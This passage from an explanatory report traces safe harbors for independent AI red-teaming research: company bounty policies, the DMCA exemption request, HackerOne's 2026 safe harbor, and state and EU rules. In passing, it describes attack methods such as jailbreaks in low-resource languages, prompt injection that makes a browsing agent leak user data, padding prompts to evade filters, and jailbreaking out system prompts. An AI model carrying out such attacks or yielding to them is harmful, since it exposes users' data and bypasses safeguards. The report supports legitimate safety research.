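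When the letter came out, Sayash Kapoor told VentureBeat that he did not think any company had firmly committed to a safe harbor. Some of the group soon looked to legislation. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies did not adopt them. A mid-2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists had already proposed that Congress add a safe harbor for generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the bill that included the Institute's own draft.

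| | 2018 amendment | 2022 draft law | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A change to Facebook's terms of service | A federal statute | Voluntary commitments by AI companies |
| Protected acts | Scraping public data; using temporary research accounts | Scraping, research accounts and data donation, for public information and ads | Testing AI systems, including for outputs the usage policy bans |
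| Main conditions | Inform the public; protect privacy; avoid misleading users; do not disrupt the service | Much the same, plus no help with government surveillance | Report flaws promptly; delay publishing details; avoid harm and other people's data |
| Who judges good faith | Facebook | The researcher first, then a court | A court in a lawsuit; for accounts, the company and ideally an independent reviewer |
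| Account protection | Yes, because the research would no longer break the terms | None | "All reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers, with appeals and reinstatement |

In how it treats researchers' accounts, the 2024 proposal is closer to the 2018 amendment than to the 2022 draft law it cites. Its legal part would suspend the company's rules for the research, much as the amendment would have done, and its technical part restores a protection for accounts that the draft law left out.

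### Does the comparison with social media hold?

Account protection matters even more for AI research. Much of what researchers studying Facebook wanted was already visible to other users, but a chatbot's answer normally goes only to the person who asked for it. Most of the leading systems also require an account, so a researcher who loses the account can usually no longer study the system. The main exception is a model that people can download and run themselves. Longpre and his co-authors said this was one reason so much red teaming used Meta's Llama models.

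The dangers also differ. The Institute's conditions were largely meant to protect the privacy of Facebook's users, whom a careless researcher could expose. AI systems can leak personal data too, but the larger worry is their output. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon now has the instructions, and publishing the method could let others get them too. The 2024 conditions therefore borrow the 90-day delay from security research. The delay suits a dangerous technique better than journalism, and the 2018 amendment would have let a reporter publish without first telling Facebook what she had found.

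Telling researchers from abusers, the problem Facebook cited, is harder for AI in one respect, since both may type exactly the same request. Longpre and his co-authors thought the problem "tractable" with independent reviewers. Their legal safe harbor mostly avoids it, because nobody has to decide who is a researcher until there is a lawsuit. The technical safe harbor requires an earlier decision, because an abuser whose account stays open can keep extracting harmful material while a reviewer considers the case.

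The Knight First Amendment Institute's argument that a safe harbor would not help malicious users applies only in part to the 2024 proposal. Platforms would keep all their technical defenses under the Institute's draft law, whereas the technical safe harbor asks AI companies to hold back one of theirs. Klyman and colleagues nevertheless applied the argument to both halves of their proposal.

Registration reduces the risk by reintroducing a credentials requirement. That requirement might exclude an independent journalist with no recognized institution, but it would have admitted Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge University psychologist whose app supplied Cambridge Analytica with data. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" concedes in an appendix that it needed to engage more with counterarguments and that the trade-offs deserved more empirical study.

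The 2024 proposal concerned systems already on the market, and neither kind of safe harbor gives outsiders access to what a company keeps private. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that many of the most important findings about advanced AI now come from tests of unreleased models, which nobody outside the companies can reproduce.

### Reid Southen's three bans

Reid Southen, an artist, is the only one of the 23 authors listed without an institution. He had found that the image generator Midjourney produced near copies of copyrighted film images from simple prompts. He and Marcus published examples with recognizable actors and characters in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*.

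Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney first banned him within eight hours of his doing the investigation and posting the results. It then banned him twice more, costing him almost $300. The company gave no justification, so the link to his research is an inference, though the timing supports it. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

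Southen's offense appears to have been what he asked Midjourney to draw and then published. If Midjourney had adopted the 2018 amendment, an account he opened solely to continue testing might have qualified as a research account, but the amendment would not have lifted a rule against the prompts themselves.

The 2022 draft would have helped him less. It applied to services that facilitate public interactions between users, which doesn't describe an image generator well. Even if a court had decided that an image generator qualified, the draft would not have kept his accounts open.

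The 2024 proposal covers Southen's kind of research, and in its model wording the company promises not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests. But to benefit, Southen would have had to work differently. He posted his results at once, while the disclosure rules would normally have required him to report them to Midjourney first and wait. Under the procedure the proposal sketches, Midjourney could also have suspended him for not registering. Even if he had registered, he would have struggled to meet the first test because he had no institution behind him. He would have had a better chance on appeal, because the proposal would have added published criteria and, ideally, an outside reviewer to Midjourney's existing appeals process.

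## Have AI companies and lawmakers granted such protection since 2024?

AI companies have granted parts of this protection. They now invite reports about more kinds of flaws than they did in 2024, and some promise not to sue people who report security bugs. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not promise in their disclosure policies to keep a researcher's account open, the protection Southen lacked, and Congress has not passed a safe harbor for AI research.

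### What the companies promise

OpenAI moved first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. Longpre and his co-authors noted that it was still unclear which activities this covered. A doctoral student testing ChatGPT for racial bias would presumably have qualified, but a reporter running the same tests might not have counted as academic.

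That phrase has since disappeared. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, in its November 20, 2025 version, welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but makes no promise about lawsuits or accounts. The company refers them to the detailed rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Any remaining legal protection would have to be in those rules.

The bounty at first excluded the behavior of OpenAI's models. When it opened in April 2023, its host, Bugcrowd, explained that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws. Researchers can now report, for example, that an attacker's text hijacks OpenAI's browsing agent and makes it leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half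 the time.

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, remain outside the public program. Zheng-Xin Yong's discovery that GPT-4 would answer forbidden requests in languages with little digital text would therefore probably not qualify. OpenAI also said nothing in its announcement about lawsuits, accounts or who judges good faith. Its offer to pay for certain findings does little for a researcher looking for something else.

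OpenAI works on some jailbreaks with outsiders whom it chooses. Applicants to its bounty for biological risks submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company also vets and commissions a network of red teamers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026). These outsiders may well find serious flaws, but their work is not independent evaluation, because OpenAI selects them.

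Anthropic is clearer about lawsuits, promising in its bug bounty policy of May 7, 2026 not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. As in 2024, it reserves "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith, but it adds that it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still covers flaws that researchers have already disclosed, which removes some of the uncertainty of a contractual safe harbor.

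The policy covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful output and false answers, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address. Anthropic's promise not to sue applies to research done "in accordance with this Policy", so it probably does not cover testing for these problems. Anthropic does offer bounties for flaws in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Its 2024 bounty for jailbreaks was by invitation, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

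In the 2024 comparison, Google had no safe harbor for research beyond security, and Meta had a partial one. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reported that some companies supported the idea but that many legal teams did not want to take a risk the law did not require. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

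### The request for a copyright exemption

Some of the 2024 authors also tried to remove one of the legal risks directly. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids getting around the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be copyrighted, so a researcher who gets around a company's safeguards might break this law without copying anything. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research.

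Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Several groups wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. On March 19, 2024, two weeks after the open letter came out, academics including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre filed a comment in support and attached the letter.

The academics argued that AI companies put technological barriers in researchers' way by suspending accounts, filtering prompts, blocking outputs and limiting how many requests a user can send. Researchers often have to get past these barriers to test a model, for instance by adding text to a prompt so that a filter misses it. The academics maintained that such testing did not infringe copyright and that the fear of liability under section 1201 made the risk of losing an account worse. They cited Southen's bans from Midjourney as one example.

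The proposed exemption had support inside the government. The Justice Department's computer crime section recommended that the Copyright Office consider how to cover good-faith research into bias and other harmful outputs, and Senator Mark Warner urged the office to consider an expansion. But the exemption would have been narrow. The proposed text, which Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) reproduces, states that the exemption is no defense under other laws, including the CFAA. The council and the academics acknowledged that companies could still enforce their terms of service.

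Groups representing copyright owners replied that the researchers' obstacle was contracts, and that the Copyright Office could not excuse anyone from a contract. They also feared that an exemption for any device running AI would cover DVD players and televisions.

In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But it doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense, and it took their examples in turn:

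- A login system does control access to a work. But a banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without authorization.
- A rate limit requires users to hold back, whereas the law is about measures that require them to supply something, such as a password. The usual way to cope with a limit is to wait longer between requests, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
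- Filters and safety training stop some requests, but an almost endless variety of other prompts gets through, so they do not lock anyone out of the work. The office also saw no sign that the software processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.

The office also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. In one study that the supporters cited, the researchers had cut short their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions, and they had not mentioned copyright law. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the office saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201. The office also cited the 2024 paper's own statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

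The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, disagreed in part. It accepted that section 1201 does not cover creating new accounts or getting around rate limits. But companies give their models hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may train the models not to reveal them. The agency thought a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract those instructions would be circumventing a technological measure. This is a stronger example than most of those the academics offered, because the researcher gains access to a particular text that the company has withheld. The Register still thought the law was unlikely to cover jailbreaks as the supporters had described them.

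The decision is good evidence that companies' control of accounts held back research on hosted chatbots more than circumvention law did. The concrete examples before the office involved suspensions and bans. The office also noted that researchers had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models, where no company could cut off their access.

The office's decision is weaker evidence that researchers had nothing to fear from the law, because the office wanted examples of projects that section 1201 had stopped, and these are as hard to find as the abandoned investigations of Facebook. It also considered only one statute. Klyman and his two co-authors had already written in June 2024 that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers might still face liability under the CFAA.

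The refusal did help researchers in one way. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that a researcher whom a company threatens under section 1201 can now cite the office's view that common testing techniques fall outside it. But a court could still disagree with the Register, and she considered only the techniques in front of her. She had also worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that other research was illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said the refusal was no judgment on the policy behind the research and that Congress or other agencies might want to act.

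### Reporting flaws to more than one company

By March 2025 the campaign had widened from protecting researchers to getting their findings used. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields, argued that many flaws in general-purpose AI are never reported to the companies that could fix them, because researchers have no legal protection and no good channel for reports. Some researchers keep quiet, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

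Some flaws affect more than one company's AI systems. One of the studies before the Copyright Office tested adversarial prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Bard. To report a flaw shared by all three, a researcher would usually have to find three reporting channels and work out three sets of rules. The 34 authors proposed better reporting, a central system for passing reports on, and safe harbors for people who report flaws. They also wanted governments to favor systems open to outside evaluation when buying AI.

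Nadine Farid Johnson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's policy director, wrote that these recommendations built on the Institute's long campaign for a safe harbor for platform researchers. She said the 34 authors wanted to require companies to offer safe harbors, whereas the 2024 letter had asked for voluntary ones. But the Institute's proposals for social media did not include a central reporting system. The Institute wanted journalists to inform the public, while the authors also wanted researchers to inform every company that could fix a flaw.

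Anthropic's 2026 policy partly allows for a shared channel for reporting flaws. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services, but it asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw in its own systems until it gives written permission. A shared channel would require companies to agree on when to give that permission.

### HackerOne's standard promise

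HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, has since written a safe harbor that any of its customers can adopt. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Derek Johnson of CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, and she thought industry had to act in the absence of that guidance.

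HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim against them. The research can cover unintended outputs and ways around a model's safety measures, which most security safe harbors leave out. HackerOne lists the 2025 paper and the June 2024 memo to Congress among the recommendations it follows.

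The exemption from terms of service could matter most because it might protect accounts from suspension, as the 2018 amendment would have done. But HackerOne calls the exemptions "limited" and does not mention suspension in its announcement.

The safe harbor also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. For example, a bank that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it cannot stop the model's developer from objecting. According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting the safe harbor also does not change which systems a bounty program covers.

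In the same guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether security research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. This is better than "sole discretion", but it does not provide the independent review Longpre and his co-authors wanted. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. After opting in, they cannot turn it off without HackerOne's help.

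HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor, though its announcement listed organizations that use its services, including Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's policy from four months later, which it publishes through HackerOne, uses its own wording and leaves Anthropic to judge good faith.

### State, federal and European rules

American states have begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the Disclose.io project reviewed ten bills from seven states. By August 24, 2026, four of them had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contained a safe harbor for good-faith security research done with the help of an AI model.

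This is a narrower issue than protection for people who evaluate AI. Disclose.io was asking about people who use a model as a tool, such as a tester hired by a hospital who uses one to interpret a scan of the hospital's network. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. They do not make the model's users liable for anything. Disclose.io infers that this duty gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, whether or not the user has permission.

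The inference is plausible but hard to test, because AI companies were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The bills are also about disasters. California's law and those modeled on it set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes. Disclose.io responds that companies will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster.

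Connecticut's law comes closest to helping researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system, so a test the owner has approved is not an attack. Developers therefore don't have to count such tests among the risks they plan for. But unlike a safe harbor, the law does not forbid developers from treating a tester as an abuser and closing the account.

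Congress has adopted one relevant measure, a provision in the defense authorization act for 2024 that told the Department of Defense to develop a bug bounty for the foundation models it was bringing into its operations. Klyman and his two co-authors pointed out that the bounty covered only security flaws and proposed extending it to unsafe behavior. They also proposed extending the safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to generative AI, but Congress has not passed that bill.

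The European Union has gone further, though through a voluntary code. Companies can sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release. They also agree not to take legal action against them for testing the models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. The companies choose the evaluators using criteria they must publish, so a researcher they turn away gains little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.
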